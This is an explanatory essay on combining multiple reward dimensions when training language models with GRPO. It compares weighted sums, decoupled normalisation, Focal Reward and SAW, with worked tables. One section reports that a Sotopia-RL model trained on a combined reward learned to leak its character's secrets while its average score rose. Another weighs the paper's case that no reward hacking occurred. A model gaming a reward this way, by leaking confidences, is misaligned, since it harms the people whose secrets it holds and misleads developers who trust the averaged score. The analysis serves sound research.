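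Fitting weights takes a few thousand comparisons of responses like those the model will produce, and the developer has to refit the weights as the model changes. SOTOPIA's seven dimensions are few and stable, so fitting may be reasonable for goal, believability and relationship, which vary in every sample. Secrecy and social rules are harder, because serious failures are rare and GPT-4's scores on both agreed poorly with people's. A statistical method would tend to give both dimensions low weights for those reasons, so a developer who cares about leaks and crimes has to set them by hand.

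## Trade-offs that an average hides

An average lets a good score on one dimension make up for a bad one on another. This is called compensation, and it is often reasonable. A seller who takes two dollars less and keeps a friend may well have done better overall. But you can't tell from the average which scores produced it. Whole-number marks on SOTOPIA's seven scales can combine in about 19.5 million ways but produce only 71 different averages. The seller who let slip that he needed cash by Friday earned a reward of 0.729, and 156,078 other combinations of marks give the same reward.

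GRPO treats all of these alike, so training can move a model from one kind of conversation to a very different kind while the average stays level or rises. The *Sotopia-RL* experiments include a clear example.

### How Sotopia-RL builds its reward

SOTOPIA's judge scores whole conversations, so its scores don't show which remarks helped. *Sotopia-RL* splits the credit among utterances, meaning whatever an agent says or does in one turn. GPT-4o first plays both sides of conversations in 100 scenarios. It then reads each finished conversation and rates how much each utterance mattered for one dimension, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a significant one. The utterance's reward on that dimension is

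$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where $G$ is the conversation's score and $A_t$ is the importance rating, converted to a number between 0 and 1. If the conversation has a goal score of 9, an utterance with an importance of 2/3 gets 6.

The program does this for goal, relationship and knowledge, rescales each by its observed range and takes the plain average of the three. The paper's general formula allows all seven dimensions with adjustable weights, but the main reward leaves out believability, financial benefit, secrecy and social rules.

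GPT-4o rates utterances with hindsight, which isn't available during a conversation. A reward model therefore learns to predict the averaged reward from the conversation so far and the new utterance. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, produces the utterances. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations (behaviour cloning) and then trains with GRPO on one utterance at a time, with 16 attempts at each.

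Hindsight raised the trained model's goal score on the hard scenarios from 6.69 to 7.81. The lower score, from training with GPT-4o ratings made without seeing what came after each utterance, was slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. In runs that rewarded only the goal, using the importance ratings to set each utterance's share raised the goal score to 7.21, from 5.61 when all utterances were treated as equally important.

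### What happened to the secrets

The table shows GPT-4o's average marks on all 90 scenarios. Every row after the first uses the same importance ratings and differs only in the dimensions rewarded and their weights. (The last three rows assume that the paper lists the weights in the same order as the dimensions.)

| Reward | Goal | Know-ledge | Relation-ship | Believ-ability | Financial | Social rules | Secret | Average |
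|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 7.80 | 4.56 | 3.08 | 8.99 | 0.57 | −0.06 | −0.09 | 3.55 |
| Believability | 7.94 | 5.07 | 3.22 | 8.99 | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 3.68 |
| Relationship | 8.33 | 5.54 | 3.95 | 8.98 | 0.65 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 3.91 |
| Knowledge | 7.76 | 6.42 | 3.00 | 8.98 | 0.63 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 3.82 |
| Goal | 8.11 | 5.74 | 3.11 | 8.99 | 0.76 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 3.80 |
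| Goal, knowledge and relationship, equally | 8.57 | 6.00 | 3.81 | 8.99 | 0.93 | −0.08 | **−0.61** | **3.94** |
| Same three, relationship doubled | 8.35 | 6.26 | 3.60 | 8.98 | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.74 | 3.90 |
| Same three, knowledge doubled | 8.45 | 6.08 | 3.58 | 8.95 | 0.77 | −0.33 | −1.18 | 3.76 |
| Same three, goal doubled | 8.12 | 5.74 | 3.23 | 8.96 | 0.72 | −0.28 | −1.31 | 3.60 |

The average rose from 3.55 after imitation alone to 3.94 with the equally weighted reward, while the secret score fell from −0.09 to −0.61. Relationship, knowledge, financial benefit and goal gained a combined 3.30 points, and the 0.52 points lost on secrecy lowered the average by only 0.07. The evaluation used two pairs of characters per scenario. If that means 180 scored conversations, they lost about 110 points in total for leaks, compared with 16 after imitation alone. Those 110 points could have come from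 11 complete leaks or 110 vague hints.

Rewarding relationship alone gave an average of 3.91 and a secret score of −0.03. The combined reward with the relationship weight doubled gave 3.90 and −0.74. Judged by their averages alone, these two models look equally good. With the goal weight doubled, the secret score fell to −1.31, but the average was still higher than after imitation.

The reward didn't include secrecy, so nothing in training directly discouraged leaks. Adding secrecy with an equal weight might not have been enough, because the plain average of all seven scores also ranks the leakier model above the imitating one. In that average, a one-point gain in knowledge offsets a one-point loss in secrecy. A model with the same gains and no leaks would score higher still, but training would have to find such a model first.

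It isn't clear why the combined reward led to leaks. All four runs that combined the three dimensions had the problem and none of the four single-dimension runs did, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Talking more doesn't seem to explain the leaks by itself. The model trained on the equally weighted reward averages 77 words per utterance and about 20 turns per conversation, compared with 37 words and 14 turns for the model trained by imitation. But the model rewarded only for its goal also talked nearly twice as much as the imitation model, and it leaked no more.

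### Which scores fall when the reward rises

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule that predicts which scores a small training step will raise and which it will lower. For a step of size $\eta$,

$$\text{change in the average of } z_m \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(z_m, r) = \eta \sum_j w_j\,\text{Cov}(z_m, z_j)$$

where the covariance is taken over the model's current responses to a prompt and then averaged over prompts. A score falls if responses that do well on it tend to have low rewards. A dimension with a negative effective weight, like conciseness in the earlier example, therefore gets worse. The same derivation covers dimensions that aren't in the reward at all.

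The rule makes the secrecy result more puzzling. If leaks had correlated with high goal, relationship or knowledge scores from the start, at least one of the single-dimension rewards should have made them more common. If they hadn't, adding the three scores together couldn't have made leaks raise the reward. However, the rule describes only the next step, and the covariances change as the model does. Perhaps the combined reward led the model to a style of conversation that the other runs never reached, such as trading confidences, where leaking does raise the reward. We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened.

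Lu and Jiang observed a similar pattern when they trained small models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With a plain weighted sum, accuracy on a 500-problem test peaked and then fell by 0.149 to 0.358, while conciseness and clarity improved. The drop was 0.101 with a method that raises a dimension's weight when its covariance with the training signal gets too low. Nearly all of the nine existing methods they tried lost accuracy in this way on a small Qwen2.5 model, but only the plain weighted sum did on a Qwen3 model of similar size.

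### The case that there was no reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at the task. *Sotopia-RL* argues that its gains are real because they hold across different conversation partners and judges, and because people see them too. On the hard scenarios, the model trained on the combined reward had a higher goal score than the one trained on goal alone with all five partner models and all five judges tested. It was also less likely than the imitating model to continue a text in a toxic way, and the two did equally well on a test of moral judgment.

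This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn to please GPT-4o. The one exception among the averages was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the partner, where the combined reward gave an average of 3.24, below the 3.35 from imitation alone, even though the goal score was higher.

The human ratings are weaker evidence for the main gain. Annotators scored goal completion in 28 conversations per model without knowing which model was which.

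| Model | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier training method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Combined reward | 7.81 | 5.89 |

From SOTOPIA-π to the goal reward, scores rise by nearly the same amount with both kinds of rater, 0.39 points from human annotators and 0.37 from GPT-4o. From the goal reward to the combined reward, GPT-4o's scores rise by 0.60 but the annotators' rise by only 0.09. With 28 conversations each, the 0.09 could easily be due to chance, and the true gain could also be larger. GPT-4o's figures match those for the full hard benchmark, so they probably cover more conversations than the annotators read.

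These tests checked whether the model really reached its goals more often. None of them targeted secret-keeping, so the model may have improved partly by giving secrets away.

The paper's claims about the weights also contradict each other. The main text justifies the plain average by saying that the choice of weights "has little impact on performance", but according to the appendix, changing them "consistently hurts performance". The figures support the appendix. On the hard scenarios, equal weights gave a goal score of 7.81, while doubling one of the weights gave 7.05, 7.27 or 7.41. The 7.05 came from doubling the weight on goal, and is lower than the 7.21 from rewarding goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth equal dimension gave 6.30, which is worse than imitation. Most of the combined reward's advantage over the goal reward on these scenarios therefore depended on weighting the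 three dimensions equally and leaving believability out.

### A balanced response that no weights select

Different weights led to different models in these experiments, but some responses can never score highest under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways, each scored for accuracy and courtesy, and accuracy has a weight of $w$.

| Response | Accuracy | Courtesy | Reward |
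|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9$w$ |
| Charming | 0.1 | 1 | 1 − 0.9$w$ |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rewards for the blunt and charming responses always add up to 1.1, so at least one of them is 0.55 or more. The balanced response never gets the highest reward, although it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other response matches it on both dimensions and beats it on one. If a GRPO group contains one of each response and the weights are equal, the advantages are 0.71 for the blunt and charming responses and −1.41 for the balanced one. Training therefore makes the balanced response less likely and the other two more likely.

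On a graph of accuracy against courtesy, the balanced response lies just below the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum can select only responses on the outer edge of the shape that such lines enclose. A balanced response scoring 0.6 on both dimensions would lie above the line and win for any weight on accuracy between 0.44 and 0.56.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example from mining. A company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. If the owner prefers the mixed site because it keeps more clients happy, there may be no prices per kilo at which a weighted sum ranks it first. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes this as a fundamental limitation of training language models with fixed weights.

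However, a model that gives the blunt response half the time and the charming one otherwise averages 0.55 on both dimensions, which beats the balanced response on both. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if a model may choose at random, the average scores it can achieve form a convex set, so every point on the line between two achievable points is achievable too. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that positive weights can then reach every Pareto-optimal way of behaving. Positive weights may miss some of these if the model must always give the same response to the same prompt. Language models normally sample their responses at random, so a weighted sum excludes no Pareto-optimal trade-off in expectation, at least for a model flexible enough to learn any mixture.

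The weights give little control over the mixture of blunt and charming responses. With equal weights, both responses earn 0.55, so every mixture also earns 0.55 and training doesn't favour an even split. If the weight on accuracy rises to 0.51, the blunt response earns 0.559 and the charming one 0.541, so the best policy is always blunt. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about any set of Pareto-optimal policies that lie on one straight line or flat surface.

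### Balance on average and balance in each response

Even a 50/50 mixture gives each user either an accurate answer with an insult or a polite answer that is mostly wrong. This counts as balanced only if the developer cares about the average scores rather than about each response.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have names for these two aims. Let $z$ be the scores of a response and $f$ the rule that combines them. The two quantities to maximise are

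$$\text{scalarised expected return: } f(\mathbb{E}[z]) \qquad\qquad \text{expected scalarised return: } \mathbb{E}[f(z)]$$

The scalarised expected return averages each score over many responses and then combines the averages, while the expected scalarised return combines the scores of each response and then averages the results. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* compares a coin toss between scores of (3, 0) and (0, 3) with a guaranteed (1, 1), combining the two scores by multiplying them. The coin toss averages (1.5, 1.5), so its scalarised expected return is 2.25, compared with 1 for the guaranteed option. But the product is 0 on every toss, so the coin toss has an expected scalarised return of 0, which is lower than the guaranteed option's 1.

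According to the survey, the scalarised expected return makes sense when the same person benefits many times and the results add up, while the expected scalarised return is more appropriate when each episode concerns a different person. A patient gets one course of treatment and gains nothing from the average over other patients. The survey adds that choosing the treatment by coin toss may also be unethical. Most users of a customer-service assistant are in the patient's position, since they ask about their own problem and read one answer.

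If $f$ is a plain average, the two quantities are always equal, so a developer who averages the scores never has to choose between them and may not notice that there was a choice.

GRPO scores each response separately and tries to raise the expected reward, so it already works towards the expected scalarised return. To encourage balance within each response, a developer can replace the average with something such as the lowest score or the product of the scores. This is harder when rewards arrive step by step. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that many standard algorithms rely on adding immediate and future rewards, which doesn't work with these alternatives.

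The best next step can then depend on what has happened so far. In another example from the survey, $f$ takes the lower of two totals, and an agent can add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should add (4, 4) to reach (7, 7). If it has (5, 0), it should add (0, 5), because (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4). In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain let the agent's choices depend on the time and the rewards collected so far. Similarly, in a conversation, a friendly remark can make up for an earlier blunt one, so a developer may want balance over the whole conversation rather than in every utterance.

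### High averages with weak criteria

Rubrics with many criteria can hide weaknesses in the same way. In *Focal Reward*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on rubrics for general and scientific questions and looked at the criteria separately. They called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 out of 10 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5. In the table, "Fixed" means that the weights stayed the same during training. The last two columns give the share of responses that passed a threshold on the hard criteria.

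| Model and questions | All criteria: untrained, fixed, Focal | Hard criteria: untrained, fixed, Focal | Passed, fixed | Passed, Focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 8.21, 8.48, 8.52 | 3.24, 5.24, 5.71 | 39.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, general | 8.33, 8.60, 8.64 | 2.87, 4.82, 5.18 | 35.9% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, general | 8.42, 8.69, 8.70 | 2.74, 4.27, 4.56 | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 8.11, 8.51, 8.55 | 3.68, 6.22, 6.63 | 39.0% | 49.4% |
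| Qwen3-8B, science | 8.41, 8.70, 8.74 | 2.58, 4.92, 5.34 | 41.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, science | 8.67, 8.84, 8.88 | 2.47, 4.85, 5.18 | 38.4% | 47.5% |

After training with fixed weights, Qwen3-30B averaged 8.69 on general questions but only 4.27 on the hard criteria. Judging by the averages before training, hard criteria made up at most 14% of the total, so a low score on them has little effect on the overall score. In one case, a fluent, detailed response ranked high under the fixed weights even though it ignored the prompt's request for a first-person role-play.

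During training with fixed weights, scores on the hard criteria rose far more than scores on the easy ones, so training didn't neglect the hard criteria entirely. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, since criteria chosen for their low scores in one measurement tend to score higher in the next.

The remedy moves weight towards criteria that the model's best responses still fail. For each group of eight responses, the program first computes rewards with the original weights. It then estimates the saturation $P_k$ of each criterion, which is the average score on it as a fraction of the maximum, with high-reward responses counting for more. Finally, it adjusts the weights and computes the rewards again:

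$$w_k^{\text{new}} \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is small, and the program rescales the new weights so that their total doesn't change. If three equally weighted criteria have saturations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their new weights are about 3%, 13% and 83%.

This raised the hard-criteria score by 0.29 to 0.47 points and the pass rate by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with fixed weights. The overall average rose by no more than 0.04, so it would have hidden both the problem and the improvement. Responses were also 17% to 32% shorter.

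On six benchmarks of general ability, writing, emotional understanding, science and medicine, the average gain over the best fixed weights was between 1.4 and 2.5 points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues report a win in all 18 comparisons, but they count the better of two versions of their method each time. Continuing to update the weights seems to be essential. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average over four benchmarks was 46.1 with fixed equal weights, 46.0 with new weights that the program computed once and then froze, and 48.6 with the full method.

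The method treats a low score as room for improvement. But a criterion may also score low because the judge misreads it or because no response could meet it, and the method then puts most of the weight on a criterion the model can't learn from. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can amplify a judge's errors.

Rules that a model nearly always keeps have the opposite problem. Suppose one response in a group of eight leaks every secret, goal scores average 7.8, and all responses count equally in the saturation estimate. Saturation is then 0.875 for secrecy and 0.78 for goal, so the penalty for the leak, relative to goal, is about a third of what it was under the original weights. If the response had lost only three points for secrecy, the relative penalty per point would be about one thirty-fourth of what it was under the original weights. A developer who used this method on SOTOPIA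 would have to exempt secrecy and social rules from it.

Focal Reward is also still a weighted sum within each group. If a group contains only blunt and balanced responses in equal numbers, courtesy is the less saturated dimension, so its weight rises to 89%. The balanced response then scores 0.5 and the blunt one 0.2, whereas the balanced response would have lost with equal weights. But if the group contains blunt, charming and balanced responses in equal numbers, both dimensions are equally saturated, the weights stay equal, and the balanced response comes last again.

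## How the training algorithm shifts the balance between dimensions

When GRPO turns rewards into advantages, it changes how much each dimension counts, sometimes by more than the developer's weights do.

### Changes that cancel out

As the SOTOPIA reward showed, GRPO cancels any positive factor $c$ that multiplies every reward and any constant $d$ added to them all:

$$\frac{(c\,r_g + d) - (c\,\text{mean} + d)}{c\,\text{std}} = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

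Only the ratios between the weights affect training, so dividing the sum of seven scores by seven or doubling all the weights makes no difference.

Differences in spread do not cancel. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of the scores on dimension $j$ within the group, $\sigma_r$ that of the combined reward, and $Z_{gj}$ the z-score of response $g$ on dimension $j$. The GRPO advantage then equals

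$$A_g = \sum_j \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma_r}\,Z_{gj}$$

Each dimension's z-scores therefore count in proportion to its nominal weight times its spread. In the earlier example, goal scores had six times the spread of believability scores, so equal nominal weights give goal six times the influence. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on training a model to convert music into programs, also warns that high-variance scores can dominate the advantage whatever weights the developer intended.

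When only one dimension varies within a group, its weight has no effect on the advantages. Suppose all four answers to a maths problem are wrong and one of them is also too long. The long answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others each get 0.58, whether the weight on length is 1 or 0.01.

### Two checks and two responses

*GDPO*, published by NVIDIA researchers in January 2026, starts with a small example in which a model gives two responses to a prompt. Each response earns one point for each of two checks it passes, so its total is 0, 1 or 2.

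| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | With decoupled normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When GRPO compares two responses, one that passes both checks while the other fails both gets the same advantage, 0.71, as one that leads by a single check. (The value is 0.71 instead of 1 because the paper's standard deviation divides by one less than the number of responses.) The paper argues that the two-check lead should produce a stronger update.

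Decoupled normalisation does this in three steps:

1. For each dimension, the program computes the z-scores of the responses within the group.
2. It multiplies each z-score by the dimension's weight and adds them up for each response.
3. It divides these sums by their standard deviation over the whole batch.

The last step stops the updates from growing as the developer adds dimensions, and without it some training runs failed to converge. The paper also subtracts the batch mean, but this has no effect because the z-scores in every group already add up to zero. Unlike GRPO, the method leaves the spread out of the formula above, so a dimension's z-scores count in proportion to $w_j$ alone.

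The paper slightly overstates the benefit of decoupling, which normalises each check's scores separately before adding them. Suppose two of three responses pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, so every total is 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0, and the paper says decoupling would give non-zero advantages. But with equal weights decoupling also gives 0, because the z-scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second. They needn't cancel with three or more dimensions, or with unequal weights.

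### Tool calling, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiments, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call outside programs. One reward, either 0 or 1, was for the format of the output. The other, from −3 to 3, was for how well the model's calls matched the correct ones. The table gives averages over five training runs and includes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

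| Model and measure | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| 1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 0% | 80.7% |
| 3B, accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | not tested | 40.9% |
| 3B, correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | not tested | 82.2% |

Without the division, a group with totals of 0 and 1 gets different advantages from a group with totals of 0 and 2, but here the model never learned the format. A likely reason is that the division enlarges the advantages in groups whose responses differ only in format. When it is left out, groups with large differences in correctness, which can reach 6 points, dominate the batch.

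These results provide little evidence about min-max normalisation, because the GRPO runs added raw scores and the correctness scale is six times as wide as the format scale. Rescaling both to 0–1 might have produced some of the same gain.

The maths experiments test the normalise-and-average recipe directly. One reward is 1 for a correct answer, and the other is 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Min-max normalisation would leave both unchanged, and GRPO gives the same result whether they are summed or averaged. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American school competition.

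| Model | Accuracy: untrained, GRPO, decoupled | Over 4,000 tokens: untrained, GRPO, decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

Training on the plain sum lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 6.7 points. Decoupling avoided nearly all of that loss and shortened the answers further. On the four maths benchmarks other than AIME, decoupling scored 0.5 to 4.5 points higher than GRPO for this model. For the two larger models, the difference on those benchmarks was between −0.9 and 0.7 points, so decoupling's accuracy advantage for them comes almost entirely from AIME, which has only 30 problems a year.

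Decoupling affected length more consistently, with fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. This is probably because GRPO gives length little influence once nearly every answer fits the limit and length scores vary little. For example, if one of 16 answers is too long and half are correct, length has about half the influence of correctness under GRPO but equal influence after decoupling. In the 1.5B model's GRPO run, but not with decoupling, the longest answers grew again after about 400 steps and the correctness reward began to fall.

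For code, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on the share of tests passed and on a length reward that it could earn only by passing every test. Decoupling raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for programs that run without errors, decoupling's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's, but it cut overlong answers by 2.7 to 4.1 points and faulty programs by 0.7 to 2.0 points.

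Adding that third reward lowered the decoupled version's pass rate on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points, while GRPO's pass rate rose on three of them. With decoupling, each dimension gets half the total weight when there are two and a third when there are three, so adding a secondary reward reduces the main one's influence unless the developer changes the weights.

### Why the easiest dimension improves first

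In the maths runs, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, both with and without decoupling.

A dimension affects training only when its scores differ within a group of attempts at the same problem. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail 72% of the time, and correctness then contributes nothing. If half its answers are short enough, 16 attempts almost always include both short and long answers, so brevity almost always contributes. The same habit of writing briefly also earns reward on every prompt, whereas different problems need different methods.

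A model can learn a substantive dimension such as correctness before a superficial one such as format. In the tool-calling runs in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), format improved quickly only after correctness had levelled off, at 25 to 30 steps. An untrained model that gets the format right 4.7% of the time will fail in all four attempts on 82% of prompts, so format scores can differ, and affect training, in at most 18% of groups. Correctness has partial credit, and *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its scores differed in 61% of groups during the first ten steps of a similar task.

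### Lowering the weight on length

If a model becomes less accurate as it shortens its answers, the natural response is to reduce the weight on length. The NVIDIA researchers tried this with the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned length reward, which the model earns only if the answer is short enough and correct. Each cell shows accuracy on AIME, then the share of answers over 4,000 tokens.

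| Length weight | GRPO, plain | Decoupled, plain | GRPO, conditioned | Decoupled, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

With the plain length reward, the share of overlong answers barely changed until the reward's weight fell to 0.25, and even then it stayed below 5%. *GDPO* attributes this to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Another possible explanation is that lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.25 changes the gaps between scores but not their order. At any weight between 0 and 1, a correct short answer scores highest, followed by a correct long one, a wrong short one and a wrong long one. And if the answers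 in a group are all wrong or all correct, GRPO cancels the weight. GRPO's accuracy still rose by 3.1 points as the weight fell.

The conditioned reward changes the order because a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short. When every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are 0, so the model isn't trained towards shorter wrong answers. With decoupling and a length weight of 1, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now also had the expected effect on length.

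The paper's claim that GRPO fails to turn the looser limit into better accuracy holds only at a weight of 1. At a weight of 0.25, conditioning raised average accuracy across the five maths benchmarks from 68.8% to 70.6% with GRPO and from 69.3% to 71.2% with decoupling. Switching from GRPO to decoupling added only 0.5 or 0.6 percentage points. Here, changing the reward improved accuracy about three times as much as changing the algorithm, although decoupling still produced fewer overlong answers.

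### Other tests of decoupled normalisation

*MO-GRPO* (2025), which slightly predates GDPO, reweights each reward according to its variance so that all of them contribute evenly. It reports better results than GRPO on machine translation and instruction following. The reweighting removes the need to tune the scales by hand, but making the rewards contribute evenly is still a choice of weights.

Two teams that adopted decoupling for their own tasks found large benefits over a summed reward. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe images, using three rewards between 0 and 1 for correctness, coverage and language. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can write several tokens at once, rewarding it for correct answers and speed. Zhai and colleagues repeated their training runs, so their figures include standard deviations.

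| Task | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions, accuracy and coverage score (Ye and colleagues) | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| School maths, % correct (Hu and colleagues) | 88.9 | 85.3 | 90.3 |
| Database queries, 3B, % correct (Zhai and colleagues) | 53.88 | 65.37 ± 1.18 | 67.32 ± 1.66 |
| Database queries, 7B, % correct (Zhai and colleagues) | 69.28 | 70.93 ± 0.32 | 71.55 ± 0.27 |
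| Instruction following, 4B, average % (Zhai and colleagues) | 58.26 | 61.12 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.77 |
| Instruction following, 7B, average % (Zhai and colleagues) | 50.15 | 56.54 ± 0.62 | 56.67 ± 0.77 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, % correct (He and colleagues) | 31.25 | 32.55 | 33.82 |
| Tool calling, 3B, % correct (He and colleagues) | 34.57 | 36.27 | 35.58 |

Where the researchers repeated the training, decoupling helped by 0.1 to 2 points, and the differences on instruction following are well within the variation between runs. The big gains come from runs where the summed reward left the model worse than before training. So decoupling may be more useful for preventing a collapse than for improving a run that already works.

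The collapse on image descriptions resembles the one on AIME. The model trained on the summed reward wrote captions about a quarter shorter than the untrained model's, possibly because a short caption contains fewer mistakes. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem with their speed reward, where speed alone determines the advantages if every answer in a group is wrong. They therefore skip prompts for which every answer is wrong or all the speeds are the same. Without this filter, accuracy was 87.2% instead of 90.3%.

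*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training runs, lists four attempts at decoupling, none of which beat a single reward that counted secondary scores only behind correctness. Not all four were fair tests, since one crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory. But the book blames the plain version's result on the separate normalisation of its five rewards, which diluted correctness, as the coding results would suggest.

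### Nearly saturated dimensions

He et al. object to decoupling because different dimensions finish improving at different times. The model has little left to learn from a saturated dimension, but the remaining fluctuations in that dimension's scores still get a full share of the update. Suppose four responses have nearly identical scores on one dimension, differing only because the judge is slightly inconsistent, while the first response is clearly better on the other.

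| Response | Nearly saturated score | Other score | GRPO advantage | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **1.72** | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.40 | **0.84** |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.66 | −0.58 |

GRPO favours the first response, but decoupling favours the second because it turns a difference of 0.05 from the mean into a z-score of 1.41. Noise in the saturated dimension can also affect the ranking under GRPO. If the first response had scored only 0.04 on the other dimension, that noise would have decided which response had the higher sum.

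The objection is weaker for rewards that a program computes. If a check gives every response in a group the same result, its z-scores are all zero and it contributes nothing to that update. Zhai and colleagues found that the proportion of tool-calling groups in which correctness varied fell to about 10% during training. If a language-model judge's scores keep varying between 9 and 10 out of 10, decoupling keeps enlarging those differences.

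Sometimes the developer cares about a rare difference on a saturated dimension, such as a leaked secret. Decoupling doesn't reliably protect against such leaks either. The two antique-chair sellers from earlier both had raw scores totalling 21, although the second gave away his most damaging secret. Suppose their group contains two more conversations in which the seller keeps every secret, and all four conversations score 9 for believability and 0 for social rules.

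| Conversation | Goal | Knowledge | Relationship | Financial | Secret | GRPO advantage | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Second seller | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −10 | 0 | **4.49** |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −3.18 |
| Fourth | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | **1.41** | −1.09 |

GRPO neither encourages nor discourages either seller, while decoupling encourages only the one who leaked everything. His leak subtracts only 1.65 because it also widened the spread used to compute his z-score. His modest leads on the other four dimensions add between 1.41 and 1.61 each. In a group of $G$ responses, no z-score can be lower than $-\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −1.73 for four responses and −3.87 for sixteen. The penalty for a single very bad score is therefore capped, though the cap is higher in larger groups.

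### Weights that change during training

The remedy in *SAW* is to recompute the weights at every step from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a dimension's scores across the batch divided by their mean:

$$w_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}, \qquad \text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

For a yes-or-no check with a pass rate of $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If the model passes one check 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the first gets 5% of the weight and the second gets 95%. A developer can use these weights with GRPO or with decoupled normalisation.

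On tool calling, the changing weights raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for the 1.5B model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for the 3B model. With decoupling, they raised accuracy from 33.82% to 34.02% for the 1.5B model and from 35.58% to 36.62% for the 3B model. On summaries of Reddit posts, scored out of 20, the gains were 0.60 points with GRPO and 0.27 points with decoupling. The changing weights added less than 3% to the training time, while an alternative that compares the updates each dimension would cause added at least 159%.

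These scores average four evaluations of each model, so they don't show how much the results of a second training run would differ. When Zhai and colleagues added the method to decoupled normalisation and repeated the training, accuracy on database queries fell from 67.32% to 65.92% for the 3B model and rose from 71.55% to 72.24% for the 7B one.

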